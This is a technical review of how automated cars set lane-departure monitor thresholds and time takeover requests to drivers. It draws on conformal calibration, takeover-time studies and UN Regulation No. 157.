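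Xiong and colleagues set their thresholds by counting false-alarm events per minute, treating a run of consecutive alarms as one event. With one false alarm every two minutes, their best collision monitor detected between 34% and 54% of dangerous episodes, depending on the planner. Allowing one every 30 seconds raised detection to between 71% and 84%. They could not test a rate of one false alarm an hour because their test set contained only 50 minutes of driving. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below one an hour would take about three hours of driving without a false alarm.

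A fixed false-alarm rate also helps show when the monitor or the driving conditions have changed, as when a monitor that should raise one alarm a day starts raising ten. *Spatio-Temporal Attention Graph Neural Network* (2026), which is about detecting anomalies outside driving, recommends watching for such a rise as a sign that a model is going out of date.

### Ranking past scores

Conformal calibration sets a threshold without assuming any particular curve. The engineer collects *n* scores from normal driving, chooses an acceptable false-alarm rate *α* (no relation to the Gamma parameter), and sorts the scores from lowest to highest. The threshold is the score in position

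$$k=\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. With 99 scores and a rate of 5%, it is the 95th. If the next normal score comes from the same source as the others, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It therefore has a chance of at most 5% of landing above the 95th score.

The position *k* can't exceed *n*, so *n* must be at least 1/*α* − 1. A rate of 0.1% therefore needs at least 999 scores, and with exactly 999 the threshold is the highest score. With fewer, the threshold is infinite and the monitor never raises an alarm, as *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) specifies for a robot monitor.

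The guarantee also holds only on average over the calibration sets the engineer might have collected. With 999 independent scores, there is a 5% chance that the true false-alarm rate is more than three times the 0.1% target. With more data, the true rate is likely to be closer to the target.

The guarantee does not hold for consecutive frames because it requires the scores to be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. At ten frames a second, 999 frames cover about 100 seconds of driving, perhaps on one road in one kind of light, so they are closer to one independent example than to 999. The next drive may be at night, and its scores could all be higher than any of the 999.

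Recent work on robots offers two remedies. *REDACT* (2026) takes one random frame from each of about 3,500 simulated runs. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) takes the highest score from each successful run, so its guarantee covers the chance of any false alarm during a run. Taking the highest score suits a car better because one false alarm is enough to interrupt the driver, but limiting false alarms to 0.1% of half-hour drives would take 999 drives, or about 500 hours. The same paper lists sensor drift, worn hardware and changing surroundings as conditions that weaken the guarantee, and all three affect cars.

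### Conformal thresholds in driving

Reuter, Schubert and colleagues (2026) present the closest application to lane departures in *Equalized Coverage in Motion Control Performance Prediction for Self-Adaptive Road Vehicles*. Their network predicts how far a car will stray sideways from its planned path when its steering, brakes or motors are faulty. They simulated 33,300 manoeuvres on road shapes measured in Braunschweig, Germany, and assumed 0.675 m of room on each side of the car.

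The method, conformalized quantile regression, first trains the network to predict limits that should contain the true deviation. It then checks these limits on separate runs and widens them by an amount taken from the conformal ranking. If the predicted upper limit is 0.55 m and the correction is 0.15 m, the total of 0.70 m exceeds the available room. The car could then choose a gentler manoeuvre or, at Level 3, issue a request. Unlike a reconstruction error, the threshold is a distance with a clear meaning. However, the prediction covers only how well the car follows its path, so it would not detect a path planned into the wrong lane.

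Reuter and colleagues also calibrate separately for different groups, because a limit that holds on average can still fail often in one group. Suppose the limit holds in 99% of runs with healthy actuators and 75% of runs with faulty ones. If five runs in six have healthy actuators, the limit holds in 95% of runs overall but fails in a quarter of those with faulty actuators, which matter most. Different weather conditions also need separate calibration, but *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) found only one earlier conformal method aimed at adverse driving conditions, and its published results pooled all the conditions.

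Conformal calibration can also limit misses if the engineer ranks scores from dangerous cases instead of normal ones. *Localized Conformal Safety Monitoring with Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (Marques, Fang and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to collisions in the CARLA simulator. The researchers drew the planned path on the camera image and gave it to a vision-language model, a network that processes both images and text. They labeled a path unsafe if following it for 2.5 seconds would cause a collision. They then trained a small classifier on the model's internal signals and set separate thresholds for safe and unsafe examples, aiming to miss at most 10% of the unsafe ones.

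With the Qwen model, the monitor flagged 89.6% of unsafe frames, compared with 4.6% when the researchers used the model's own answer. But it also flagged 51.8% of safe frames. With one threshold for both labels, it flagged 70.9% of unsafe frames and 15.4% of safe ones. Conformal calibration set the threshold to meet the target, but it could not make the score better at separating safe paths from unsafe ones.

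The researchers acknowledge that their frames may not be exchangeable. The 856 unsafe frames they used for the final correction came from a set of only 30 scenarios, so they amount to far fewer than 856 independent examples. The monitor still came close to its target on new scenarios.

Even with a conformal guarantee, a separate setting may also determine when a human is involved. *SafePath* (2025) describes a planner based on a language model that keeps a set of candidate paths likely to include the correct one and can pass uncertain cases to a human. With its path-similarity threshold set to 0.85, the planner never passed a case to a human, whether the tolerated error rate was 5% or 30%.

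### Choosing from recorded failures

With enough recorded departures, an engineer can try every threshold on the same data and plot recall against the false-alarm rate. The engineer can then choose the threshold with the highest recall within a limit on false alarms, or the one with the least total harm from missed departures and false alarms. The second method does not require calibrated probabilities.

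The earlier table has 16 hits, 4 misses and 64 false alarms. Suppose a lower threshold would catch two more departures and raise 300 more false alarms. Using the figures from the cost rule, the 302 extra requests cost 302*C*, and the two extra hits avert 1,600*C* of harm, so the lower threshold is better. On the curve, if *π* is the share of stretches that end in a departure, the best point is where the slope is

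$$\frac{\Delta\,\text{recall}}{\Delta\,\text{false-alarm rate}}=\frac{1-\pi}{\pi}\cdot\frac{C}{qL-C}$$

For the table, *π* is 0.2% and the slope is about 0.62. Lowering the threshold is worthwhile as long as each extra percentage point of false alarms adds at least 0.62 points of recall.

The choice of threshold is unstable when failures are rare. With only 20 departures, the table's recall of 80% has a 95% confidence interval from about 56% to 94%. If the engineer wants 95% recall on 20 departures, the monitor may miss only one, so the second-lowest score sets the threshold. Adding or removing a single unusual departure could change the threshold a lot. The recorded failures also come from one version of the software, so after an update that fixes most of them, the engineer has to start collecting again.

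Counting frames instead of departures makes the sample look larger, but there are still too few departures. *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (2026) takes one score from each run, that of the hardest frame to detect, and applies the conformal ranking to those scores. The minimum sample size then applies to runs with a failure, so a 5% miss rate needs at least 19 such runs and a 1% miss rate needs 99. *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (2025) likewise sets its alert level from flights that became unsafe, to limit the share of them it fails to flag early enough.

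Trying many thresholds on a small sample also tends to select one that performed well by luck. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* guards against this by testing each candidate statistically against two performance targets at once. Its method selects the accepted threshold with the most early detections, or none if every candidate fails. For a carmaker with 20 recorded departures, the correct result could well be that no threshold is acceptable.

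### Staged warnings and flickering scores

A car can also respond in stages, as in the work of Michelmore, Wicker and colleagues, and slow down before it issues a request. The cost rule can set the threshold for each stage. Suppose slowing down has a tenth of the cost of a request and averts 30% of the harm instead of 80%. Slowing down is then worthwhile once the risk passes 0.033%. Adding a request costs another 0.9*C* and averts another 50% of the harm, so it is worthwhile above 0.18%. This threshold is higher than the original 0.125% because the car can now respond to moderate risks by slowing down, at a lower cost.

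Ríos Insua and colleagues use a standard warning and a critical one, and suggest making repeated alerts louder. The flight-testing monitor can show the pilot a continuous measure of risk. That suits a test pilot who is watching the instruments, but a Level 3 driver may be reading, so any warning stage meant for the driver has to attract attention.

Scores also fluctuate between frames, so a single high score may be noise. Under a persistence rule, the car requests intervention only after the score has been high for several frames in a row. If each frame has an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, the chance of three in a row is one in a million. But if a false alarm in one frame makes one in the next 90% likely, the chance of three in a row is about 0.8%, only slightly below the 1% for a single frame. Persistence therefore removes brief noise but not longer false alarms, such as those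 caused by a long shadow or a wet road.

Waiting for the third frame also reduces lead time. At ten frames a second, the wait takes 0.2 seconds, in which a car at 108 km/h travels 6 m. A sensible compromise is to skip the wait when the score is extremely high.

If the car uses a single threshold and the score hovers around it, the car could keep asking the driver to take over and then offering to drive again. Separate on and off levels help avoid this. For example, the car might issue a request at 0.125% but not offer automated driving again until the risk has stayed below 0.05% for ten seconds. Ending a request early because the score has dropped is also risky, since the driver may already be taking the wheel and may not know whether they or the car is driving.

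### Thresholds that vary with place and speed

The cost rule implies that the threshold should depend on what is beyond the lane line. The threshold is 0.625% for an empty paved shoulder if *L* is 200*C*, and 0.025% for oncoming traffic if *L* is 5,000*C*. It should also depend on speed, because at higher speeds a crash does more harm and the driver has less time to respond. But *p* should already include the greater sideways error at high speed, so lowering the threshold to account for that error would count it twice.

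Thresholds based on normal scores may also need to vary with driving conditions. A score may run higher at night even when the car drives equally well, so a single threshold would give too many false alarms at night or miss too many failures by day. *ReAP* (2026) addresses a similar problem in robots by setting different thresholds for different stages of a task. A drive has no fixed sequence of stages, but an engineer could set thresholds by road type, lighting or the phase of a lane change.

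If scores are higher on bends because departures are more likely there, equalising the false-alarm rate between bends and straights will suppress requests where they are most needed. The engineer first has to check whether the higher scores come with more departures. Each road type also needs its own data, so ten road types with a conformal rate of 0.1% would require at least 9,990 independent scores in total.

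Marques and colleagues let the threshold vary continuously with the scene by giving more weight to past examples that resemble the current one. With Qwen, this raised the share of unsafe frames flagged from 77.5% to 89.6%, but nearly doubled false alarms, from 27.7% to 51.8% of safe frames.

### Four decision rules for lane-keeping assistance

Most of these refinements have not been tested directly on lane departures. *Prediction-Uncertainty-Aware Threat Detection for ADAS* (Dahl, Rodrigues de Campos and Fredriksson, 2023) is an exception. It compares four rules for using uncertainty in lane-keeping assistance, where the human drives and the car steers briefly if it is about to leave the lane unintentionally. It combines each rule with five prediction models trained on driving data.

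*Machine Learning-Based Prediction Models and Threat Detection for Lane-Keeping Assistance* (Dahl, 2023) describes data from 3,150 hours of driving by professional drivers in Volvo cars. All assistance was switched off, so the recordings show what happened when no system intervened. To compare the rules fairly, the researchers adjusted the thresholds until each system's average triggering time matched the intended warning time. Otherwise, a system might seem to catch more departures just because it triggered later, when departures are easier to predict.

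An average can hide bad timing, though. Interventions at 0.2 and 1.8 seconds before a departure average one second, but the one at 0.2 seconds is probably useless. Dahl's evaluation method therefore also counts an intervention as correct only if it falls within a set window around the intended time.

The best decision rule depended on the warning time. A rule that Dahl calls "robust transient sensitive" did best one second ahead, and a "robust disjoint transient sensitive" rule was preferable at two seconds. An engineer who needs a longer warning should therefore retest both the decision rule and the threshold at that lead time. Using the uncertainty made a significant difference when the inputs contained anomalies, such as sensor faults.

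The result applies only partly to requests, because these rules are meant to hold back an intervention when the prediction is untrustworthy. The rules do this because unwanted steering annoys drivers, and Dahl cites a figure of 35% for US vehicle users who switch lane-keeping assistance off or do not use it. Holding back is reasonable when a human is already driving, but in a Level 3 car, the sensor fault that should stop a lane-keeping assistant from steering may be the reason to issue a request.

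## Giving the driver enough time

A request is useful only if the driver can steer the car back on course before it leaves its lane. Zhang (2019) divides a takeover into stages in which the driver perceives the alert, works out what it means, decides what to do, moves hands and feet to the controls, and steers or brakes. *Exploring the Temporal Design of Olfactory-Auditory Takeover Reminders in SAE Level 3* (2026) adds a final stage, in which the driver steadies the car.

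### How long each step takes

Few people drive Level 3 cars, so most of the evidence comes from driving simulators or "Wizard of Oz" cars, in which a second person drives from the back seat while the person at the front believes the car is driving itself. S&P Global (2026) reported that BMW was dropping its eyes-off Level 3 system from the 7 Series and that Mercedes-Benz was expected to drop its own from the S-Class and EQS.

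*Driver Visual Attention Before and After Take-Over Requests During Automated Driving* (Pipkorn, Dozza and Tivesten, 2024) reports a study of such a car on public roads in Gothenburg, in which 30 Volvo employees each received four requests. At the moment of the request, 37% of the drivers' gazes were on the road. One second later this had fallen to 8%, because most drivers had looked down at the instrument display, where a message and a shrinking bar showed how much of the six seconds allowed was left. The alert drew their eyes away from the road just when they needed to see where the car was going. Their attention to the road took about 15 seconds to return to its level in manual driving.

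*Driver response to take-over requests in real traffic* (Pipkorn, Tivesten and colleagues, 2023), which apparently used the same drives, found that the order of the steps varied from person to person. In 72% of cases the driver first looked at the instrument display, and everyone had switched the automation off within ten seconds.

Drivers also took control before they understood the situation in an earlier simulator experiment. In *Takeover Times in Highly Automated Driving (Level 3)*, Kuehn, Vogelpohl and Vollrath tested 60 people aged 20 to 76 at 120 km/h. After a very distracting task, 90% had looked at the road within 3 to 4 seconds, had their hands and feet in position within 6 to 7, and had switched the system off within 7 to 8. They needed 12 to 15 seconds to check a mirror and the speedometer. A driver can steer back towards the middle of a lane without checking a mirror, but this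 is unsafe if the car is already partly in the next lane.

### How much takeover times vary

*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviews 100 articles. In one collection of 520 cases, the mean takeover time was 2.72 seconds, but the means of individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, partly because researchers define a takeover differently. Liang and colleagues use the driver's first deliberate input, usually turning the steering wheel more than two degrees or pressing the brake pedal beyond 10% of its travel. Other researchers use the moment the driver presses a button to switch the system off, which usually comes later.

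A minority of drivers also take much longer than average to take over. Shi and Bengler (2022), in *Non-driving related tasks' effects on takeover and manual driving behavior*, recorded 94 takeovers by members of the public in a Wizard of Oz car on a test track. The mean time to press the takeover button was 7.0 seconds after watching a film, 6.8 after reading and typing, and 5.7 after playing Tetris. Individual takeovers ranged from 2.8 to 14.6 seconds, and eight took more than ten. The drivers had no reason to think the request was urgent, which probably slowed them down.

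A designer who allows only for the mean will leave many drivers too little time. The times after the film had a standard deviation of 2.5 seconds. If they follow a log-normal distribution, which has a long upper tail, 11% of drivers would need more than ten seconds, 5% more than 11.7 and 1% more than 14.8. Shi and Bengler observed a similar share above ten seconds, four drivers in 31.

The influences on takeover time are less settled:

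- **Other tasks.** These generally lengthen takeovers, according to *A Review of Methods for Predicting Driver Take-Over Time* (2025). The kind of task may matter less. A simulator study, *Impact of SA-related visual characteristics on driver takeover reaction time* (2026), found no significant difference between tasks.
- **Age.** Liang and colleagues cite one study in which older drivers were slower and another that found no difference. In the 2026 simulator study, middle-aged drivers had the longer reaction times.
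- **Traffic.** Drivers in dense traffic probably need more time to complete the takeover safely, but Liang and colleagues say that researchers have not yet tested this relationship enough.
- **Light.** Shi and Bengler's drivers took 0.9 to 1.9 seconds longer in the dark, depending on the task, although the difference fell just short of statistical significance.

A fast takeover can also be a poor one. One of Shi and Bengler's participants was typing on a laptop at night in the rain when the request came. The participant put the laptop away and pressed the button after 6.2 seconds, which would count as a fairly normal takeover. But the participant was sitting too far back to reach the accelerator, so they pulled the seat forward with one hand while steering around a dummy car with the other, and did not check a side mirror.

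The lead time therefore has to include a buffer after the driver's first input. Researchers often use a lead time of seven seconds, as in the motorway simulation at 100 km/h in *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025), but recommendations in the studies Liang and colleagues reviewed range from 5 to 15 seconds. On average, those recommendations leave a buffer of six seconds after a takeover time of 2.65 seconds. A meta-analysis Liang and colleagues cite found that drivers who have more time generally take longer to respond but perform the takeover better. However, *It's about time! Earlier take-over requests in automated driving enable safer responses* (Pipkorn, Dozza and Tivesten, 2022) found that drivers on a test track took about as long over each step whether the request came early or late, so those who received it early also braked earlier.

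### Why a longer warning is hard to give

In simulation, the best monitors provided up to three seconds of warning. That was enough at 30 mph, when a car travels about 40 m in three seconds, but at about 67 mph it travels that distance in 1.3 seconds.

Looking further ahead makes the prediction less certain. In the earlier example, a centred car had a margin of 0.8 m, and its sideways error three seconds ahead had a standard deviation of 0.35 m. Suppose that the standard deviation grows in proportion to time:

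$$\sigma(t)=0.35\times\frac{t}{3}\ \text{m}$$

The table compares the resulting chance that the car is outside the lane with the share of film-watching drivers who would have pressed the button in time. That share is calculated from the log-normal curve fitted to Shi and Bengler's results.

| Time ahead | Distance at 108 km/h | Standard deviation | Chance of being outside the lane | Drivers who have taken over |
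|---|---|---|---|---|
| **3 s** | 90 m | 0.35 m | 2.2% | 1% |
| **5 s** | 150 m | 0.58 m | 17% | 22% |
| **7 s** | 210 m | 0.82 m | 33% | 58% |
| **10 s** | 300 m | 1.17 m | 49% | 89% |
| **15 s** | 450 m | 1.75 m | 65% | 99% |

At three seconds, hardly any of these drivers would be ready, although an urgent alert would probably have made them faster. At ten seconds, most would be ready, but the calculated risk is 49% even though nothing unusual is happening. A monitor that based ten-second warnings on this spread alone would therefore sound almost constantly. Keeping the ten-second risk below the 0.125% threshold from the cost example would require a standard deviation of about 7 cm at three seconds, roughly a fifth of the assumed value.

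The result depends on how the errors build up. If they partly cancel, so that the standard deviation grows with the square root of time, the risk at ten seconds is 21%, which is still far too high. A real car also rechecks the road and corrects its path many times in ten seconds, so it would leave its lane far less than half the time. But whether it can correct its path depends on how well it will detect lane lines that are still 300 m away, and the spread of its present path gives little information about that.

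Monitors trained on past disengagements can predict further ahead because they learn to recognise difficult situations. Kuhn's monitor predicted seven seconds ahead, but it often raised false alarms. Even seven seconds would have been too short for about two in five of the film-watching drivers.

The car also cannot gain much time by braking once the danger is close. At 108 km/h, a departure point 90 m ahead is three seconds away. Fairly firm, steady braking at 3 m/s² delays the car's arrival by only about 0.7 seconds. Braking does reduce the harm if the car leaves the lane, and the lower speed may also help the car keep to its path.

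### Limits the car can foresee

Many limits are known well before the car reaches them. Maps show where their coverage ends and where the route leaves the motorway, traffic services report roadworks, and forecasts give some notice of heavy rain or snow. The system can then time the request by the distance to the limit. A driver who needs 15 seconds at 108 km/h should receive the request 450 m before the limit. If the request comes much earlier, the driver may see no reason for it. Liang and colleagues cite a study in which seven seconds was suitable at 100 to 130 km/h but too long at 80 km/h.

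Some lane departures on bends are foreseeable too. For *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) drove two Level 2 cars into right-hand bends on a test track. The table arranges their results by sideways acceleration, which is speed squared divided by the bend's radius.

| Radius and speed | Sideways acceleration | Car A | Car B |
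|---|---|---|---|
| **250 m, 60 km/h** | 1.1 m/s² | Stayed in lane | Stayed in lane |
| **500 m, 90 km/h** | 1.3 m/s² | Stayed in lane | Stayed in lane |
| **500 m, 110 km/h** | 1.9 m/s² | Stayed, 8 cm from the line | Stayed in lane |
| **500 m, 120 km/h** | 2.2 m/s² | Left the lane | Stayed in lane |
| **250 m, 90 km/h** | 2.5 m/s² | Left the lane | Stayed, 20 cm from the line |
| **250 m, 120 km/h** | 4.4 m/s² | Left the lane | Left the lane |

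Car A stayed in its lane at accelerations up to 1.9 m/s² and left it at 2.2 m/s² and above. With a map of the road ahead, it could have calculated the acceleration for each bend long before reaching it and slowed down without needing the driver. Six conditions are too few to fix a precise limit, which would also depend on the tyres and the road surface.

Worn paint, low sun and unreported roadworks give much less notice. Some of these can become foreseeable once a car has had trouble with them. If the Tesla in the Mountain View crash had recorded where its driver corrected Autosteer on earlier commutes, it could have treated the fork as a known limit. For problems that no car has encountered before, the system has only the time between the monitor's warning and the moment the car reaches the lane line.

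### Steering errors and silent failures

Drivers who are already watching the road can respond much faster. In *Evaluation of simulated Level 2 hands-free driving in real traffic*, Witt, Raisch and colleagues tested this on highways in Phoenix, Arizona, at about 65 to 70 mph. Twenty people drove a BMW with their hands off the wheel while a safety driver in the passenger seat secretly triggered two drifts towards the right shoulder. The car gave an urgent warning with only one of the drifts.

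The researchers had usable video of 18 drivers, who reacted between 0.4 and 1.4 seconds after the car began to drift. They were significantly slower without the warning, even though that drift always came second, when practice might have made them faster. All of them brought the car back, although several crossed the line with one wheel and the safety driver sometimes had to help steady the car after a strong reaction. The test included only attentive drivers, light traffic and drifts towards an empty shoulder, so it does not show what would happen if the driver were looking at a phone.

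Production cars may give hardly any warning. Li and colleagues tested two cars, and neither ever issued a takeover request. Their lane-departure warnings came only 0.47 to 0.79 seconds before the car left its lane, and the lane-keeping functions switched off as soon as the warning sounded. Car A was on average 0.2 m from the line with 0.56 seconds left, so it was drifting at about 0.36 m/s. At that rate, a centred car with a 0.8 m margin would reach the line in 2.2 seconds. Even a warning at the start of the drift would be too late for most people who had been doing something else. A Level 3 monitor therefore has to detect the problem before the car begins to drift.

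Li and colleagues conclude that a driver needs at least 1.87 seconds for a sideways takeover. They get this figure by adding the shortest lane-departure warning, 0.47 seconds, to the average of 1.40 seconds that experienced test drivers had left when they took over in front of obstacles. This makes it a weak basis for a design, and they themselves describe it as a short reference value.

Sometimes the system misses a hazard or plans an unsafe path and does not alert the driver, which is called a silent failure. Li and colleagues describe a crash in October 2022 in which a car with Level 2 assistance took a curved exit ramp at 111 km/h without slowing down. Its steering assistance switched off 2.4 seconds before impact without an alert, and the driver braked and steered only in the last 0.75 seconds.

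Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *From Awareness to Intent*, exposed 48 drivers to silent failures in a simulator, where the hazards were pedestrians, other vehicles and roadworks. In 32 of the events analysed, about 15%, the driver did not take over. Drivers were less likely to take over at night and when something initially hid the hazard. They had all practised a silent failure beforehand, so people who do not expect one might do worse. Wang and colleagues also cite earlier work on silent lane-keeping failures, in which drivers busy with another task responded more slowly and strayed from the lane more often.

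Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, examined 6,206 takeovers from Level 2 systems during ordinary lane keeping or car following on real roads. In 65.6% of the takeovers where the driver braked or steered, the driver began to do so before the system disengaged. In 2,031 cases the car was still closing on a vehicle ahead when the system disengaged, and in 78.5% of these the shortest time to collision was lower in the five seconds after disengagement than in the five seconds before. The danger is also likely to continue after a takeover when the car is drifting sideways, because the driver has to stop the drift before steering back.

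### Showing the driver the system's uncertainty

If a monitor cannot give ten seconds' notice of a departure, it could continuously show the driver a measure of uncertainty, so that the driver starts paying attention before a request. The evidence for using such a display alone is discouraging. Seeing Machines' *An Eye Gaze Heatmap Analysis of Uncertainty Head-Up Display Designs* summarises a 2024 simulator study by Gerber and colleagues in which people watched videos while the car drove. One design showed the car's uncertainty as a bar next to the video, another paused the video when the car was uncertain, and a third did both.

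The bar alone made things worse, because drivers looked at it but did not go on to check the road. Pausing the video led them to divide their attention between the video and the road, and they checked the road more when the bar was added. Usability ratings did not differ between the designs, and the interruptions did not significantly affect how much people remembered of the video. The researchers measured where people looked, so the effect of these designs on takeovers remains to be tested.

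Another option is to give a single early alert before the request. Tekkesinoglu and Kunze (2025), in *Investigating factors influencing takeover performance in conditionally automated driving*, ran an online simulation with 60 participants. In some scenarios, an alert about the system's uncertainty came before the request. Participants rated these scenarios higher for notice time, preparedness and the effectiveness of the alert, and they better understood the reason for the request. The alert made switching from another task only modestly easier, and switching remained difficult for people who were highly distracted. Ratings from an online study are weak evidence of how well the same people would steer a real car.

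Wang and colleagues tested displays of what the car had detected and where it planned to go, which could reveal a silent failure to an observant driver. One display drew boxes around detected objects, another drew the planned path on the road, and a third combined them. None showed a confidence score. The type of display had no significant direct effect on whether drivers took over. With 48 participants, the study had less than a 50% chance of detecting a medium effect, so a moderate benefit is still possible. Drivers who reported greater awareness of the situation were more likely to take over, and the boxes increased awareness compared with no display.

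Showing the planned path increased trust instead, by about 16 points on a scale where scores ranged from 0 to 91, even though participants saw the system fail repeatedly. A smooth line on the road may look reassuring even when it leads out of the lane. A car that displays its path should at least make a doubtful path look different from a reliable one, and researchers would need to test whether drivers notice.

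An early alert is most useful if it gets the driver to start paying attention again, which is the slow part of the takeover. Drivers in Gothenburg took about 15 seconds to recover their attention, so a driver who looks up when the risk first rises may be ready by the time a request is justified. The alert therefore needs a lower threshold than the request, but drivers will learn to ignore it if it sounds too often.

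### Trust, false alarms and rare requests

A driver usually cannot tell a false alarm from a correct early request, because in both cases the car is still in its lane when the alert sounds. Liang and colleagues report that drivers may take very early requests for false alarms, which is dangerous if they decide not to respond. A longer lead time can therefore reduce the number of drivers who respond, even though it gives each driver more time.

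If only one request in five is warranted, as in the earlier table of hits and misses, a driver has good reason to doubt the next one. Pakdamanian, Sheng and colleagues, in *Considering human/machine interactions*, add that frequent alarms can startle drivers and raise their stress. The rule for setting the threshold leaves out these effects because it treats each request separately and assumes a fixed benefit. If repeated false alarms from a low threshold made drivers so sceptical that a request averted 40% of the harm instead of 80%, the best threshold would double from 0.125% to 0.25%.

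DEKRA (2024) worked with Dresden University of Technology to study requests accompanied by inaccurate information, and found that a secondary task made it harder for people to detect the system's errors. Trust in the automation also played an important part.

When requests are very rare, drivers get little practice and may come to assume that the car will always warn them. Some of Witt and colleagues' participants misunderstood when the system would warn them or who was responsible for the driving, although they still reacted quickly to the drifts. People who had never used such a system were more likely to misunderstand who was responsible.

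Evidence is mixed on whether drivers get better at taking over with practice. Pipkorn, Dozza and Tivesten cite earlier research in which drivers switched the automation off faster as they gained experience of requests. Shi and Bengler found no improvement over three takeovers. Both kinds of experiment put several requests into a short session, so they reveal little about a driver who receives the first request after six months of trouble-free motorway driving. That driver may trust the car more and remember less about how to take over than any participant in these studies.

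### Can the car tell whether the driver is ready?

Some critics object to relying on a disengaged human at all. Good Morning America quotes Daniel Sperling, a transport researcher at the University of California, Davis, who is sceptical of giving American drivers Level 3 cars: "A lot can happen in 10 seconds." The findings on attention support this objection. In Gothenburg, 7% of the glances away from the road during automated driving lasted longer than 20 seconds, and the longest lasted about five minutes. Long periods with nothing to do can also make drivers sleepy, so banning films and phones might replace distraction with fatigue.

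The car can monitor the driver and predict how a takeover would go. DeepTake, part of the Safe-SCAD project, is a neural network that combines physiological measurements, a pre-drive questionnaire, vehicle data and information about the driver's other task. Pakdamanian and colleagues trained it to predict whether the driver will respond to a request, how quickly they will respond (fast, medium or slow), and how well they will drive afterwards. They considered the 61% to 79% accuracy of earlier predictors of takeover time or quality too low for practical use.

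DeepTake would need a different measure of quality for lane keeping. Its training scenarios required drivers to swerve around an obstacle, so drivers who moved 3.5 to 7 m sideways got the best rating and those who moved less got a low one. But when the car requests help because it is unsure its path stays in the lane, a driver who stays in the lane has usually done the right thing.

Predicting the driver's response also does not give the driver more time. If the model estimates that the driver needs nine seconds but the monitor can give only three, the request will come too late, however accurate the estimate. The prediction is more useful before a request is needed. Pakdamanian and colleagues suggest that the car could ask a driver who would respond too slowly to become less involved in the other task. The car could also slow down earlier, or allow films only on stretches where the next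 likely limit is far enough away.

The system's prompts can make a driver's readiness harder to judge. *Human-Aware Agentic Driving* (Feng, 2026) gives the example of a car that asks its driver to pause a film and look at some roadworks. The driver glances up and says "I'm ready." The glance may mean the driver understands the situation, or only that the driver is doing as asked. A model trained on drivers who looked up unprompted may therefore overestimate the readiness of drivers who looked up because the car asked them to.

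Feng recommends testing these models on new kinds of prompts as well as new drivers, and counting how often they wrongly predict that a driver is ready. Average accuracy can hide that error. If nine out of ten drivers are ready, a model that predicts "ready" for everyone is 90% accurate but wrong about every driver who is asleep or too absorbed in a film to respond.

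## What the rules require, and what the car does if nobody responds

A driver who is asleep or absorbed in a film may not respond to a request, so the car also needs a way to stop by itself. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) contains the main rules on requests and automatic stops for automated lane keeping on motorways. It covers Level 3 systems on roads that are closed to pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between opposing traffic. The original version limited these systems to 60 km/h. The 01 series of amendments, in force since January 2023, allows up to 130 km/h if the car can change lanes during a minimal risk manoeuvre, the automatic stop that follows an unanswered request.

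The United Nations treaty record (2020) lists 57 parties that apply the regulation, including the European Union, Japan and the United Kingdom, but not China or the United States. The UN continues to amend the text. One supplement, described in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2025), limits ordinary lane changes to roads where the car can assess and handle the speed of an approaching vehicle.

### When the car must make a request

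The system must keep the car in its lane and prevent it from unintentionally crossing a lane marking. Under the United Nations text, a car crosses a marking when the outer edge of its front tyre passes the marking's outer edge, so a tyre may run on the paint. This is slightly more lenient than the earlier calculations, in which the lane margin ends where the car's side reaches the line. A suitably equipped car may cross a marking on purpose to change lanes, avoid a collision, make way for emergency vehicles or pass an obstacle that partly blocks the lane. These exceptions do not cover a car that enters a gore because it has mistaken the gore for its lane.

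The regulation divides the situations that require a request into planned and unplanned events. A planned event is known in advance, such as the exit where the route leaves the motorway. The car must make its request early enough to stop before that point if nobody responds. Unplanned events include roadworks, bad weather and missing lane markings. The car must make a request as soon as it detects one. It must also make a request immediately if a failure prevents it from meeting the regulation's requirements.

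The driver can also trigger a request, for example by unbuckling the seat belt or leaving the seat for more than a second. To count the driver as available, the car must have detected at least two separate signs in the last 30 seconds, such as blinking or a deliberate head movement. If it hasn't, it warns the driver, and if the warning continues for 15 seconds, it makes a request.

If a driver falls asleep just after passing both checks and the manufacturer uses all the time allowed, the car could drive for 30 seconds before the warning, another 15 before the request and another 10 before it starts to brake. At 130 km/h, it would travel about 2.1 km before stopping.

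### One request at 130 km/h

The table shows what happens after one unanswered request if the car holds 130 km/h for ten seconds and then brakes at 4 m/s², the highest deceleration the system should normally aim for.

| Time | What the car does | Distance travelled |
|---|---|---|
| **0 s** | Shows a picture of hands on a steering wheel, adds a sound or vibration, and stops films and games on its own screens | 0 m |
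| **4 s at the latest** | Makes the alert more urgent and includes a warning the driver can feel | 144 m |
| **10 s at the earliest** | Begins the minimal risk manoeuvre, with hazard lights and a more urgent signal | 361 m |
| **13 s** | May begin a lane change (earlier in some cases) | 451 m |
| **19 s** | Comes to a standstill | 524 m |

During the first ten seconds, the system must continue driving. It may slow down, but it must not stop unless the situation requires it, for example because something is blocking the road. The driver can take over by holding the wheel if the car confirms that the driver is attentive. After an automatic stop, the system switches off, and the driver cannot use it again until they restart the engine.

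The regulation sets a minimum wait of ten seconds but no maximum. In the test-track study described earlier, about one in ten drivers watching a film would have needed more than ten seconds to take over.

The car may also reach the problem long before the ten seconds are over. A system approved for 130 km/h must be able to detect the road and traffic at least 150 m ahead, a distance the car covers in 4.2 seconds at that speed. If the lane markings end 150 m ahead and the car makes its request at once, it will reach the unmarked stretch soon after the alert becomes more urgent. It must then drive without markings for almost six seconds, or 211 m, before it may begin the automatic stop.

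To cover that distance, the car needs a guide besides the stored direction of the lane, such as a detailed map, a roadside barrier or the vehicle ahead. On a straight road, an uncorrected heading error of 0.2 degrees would use up almost all of a 0.8 m lane margin over 211 m.

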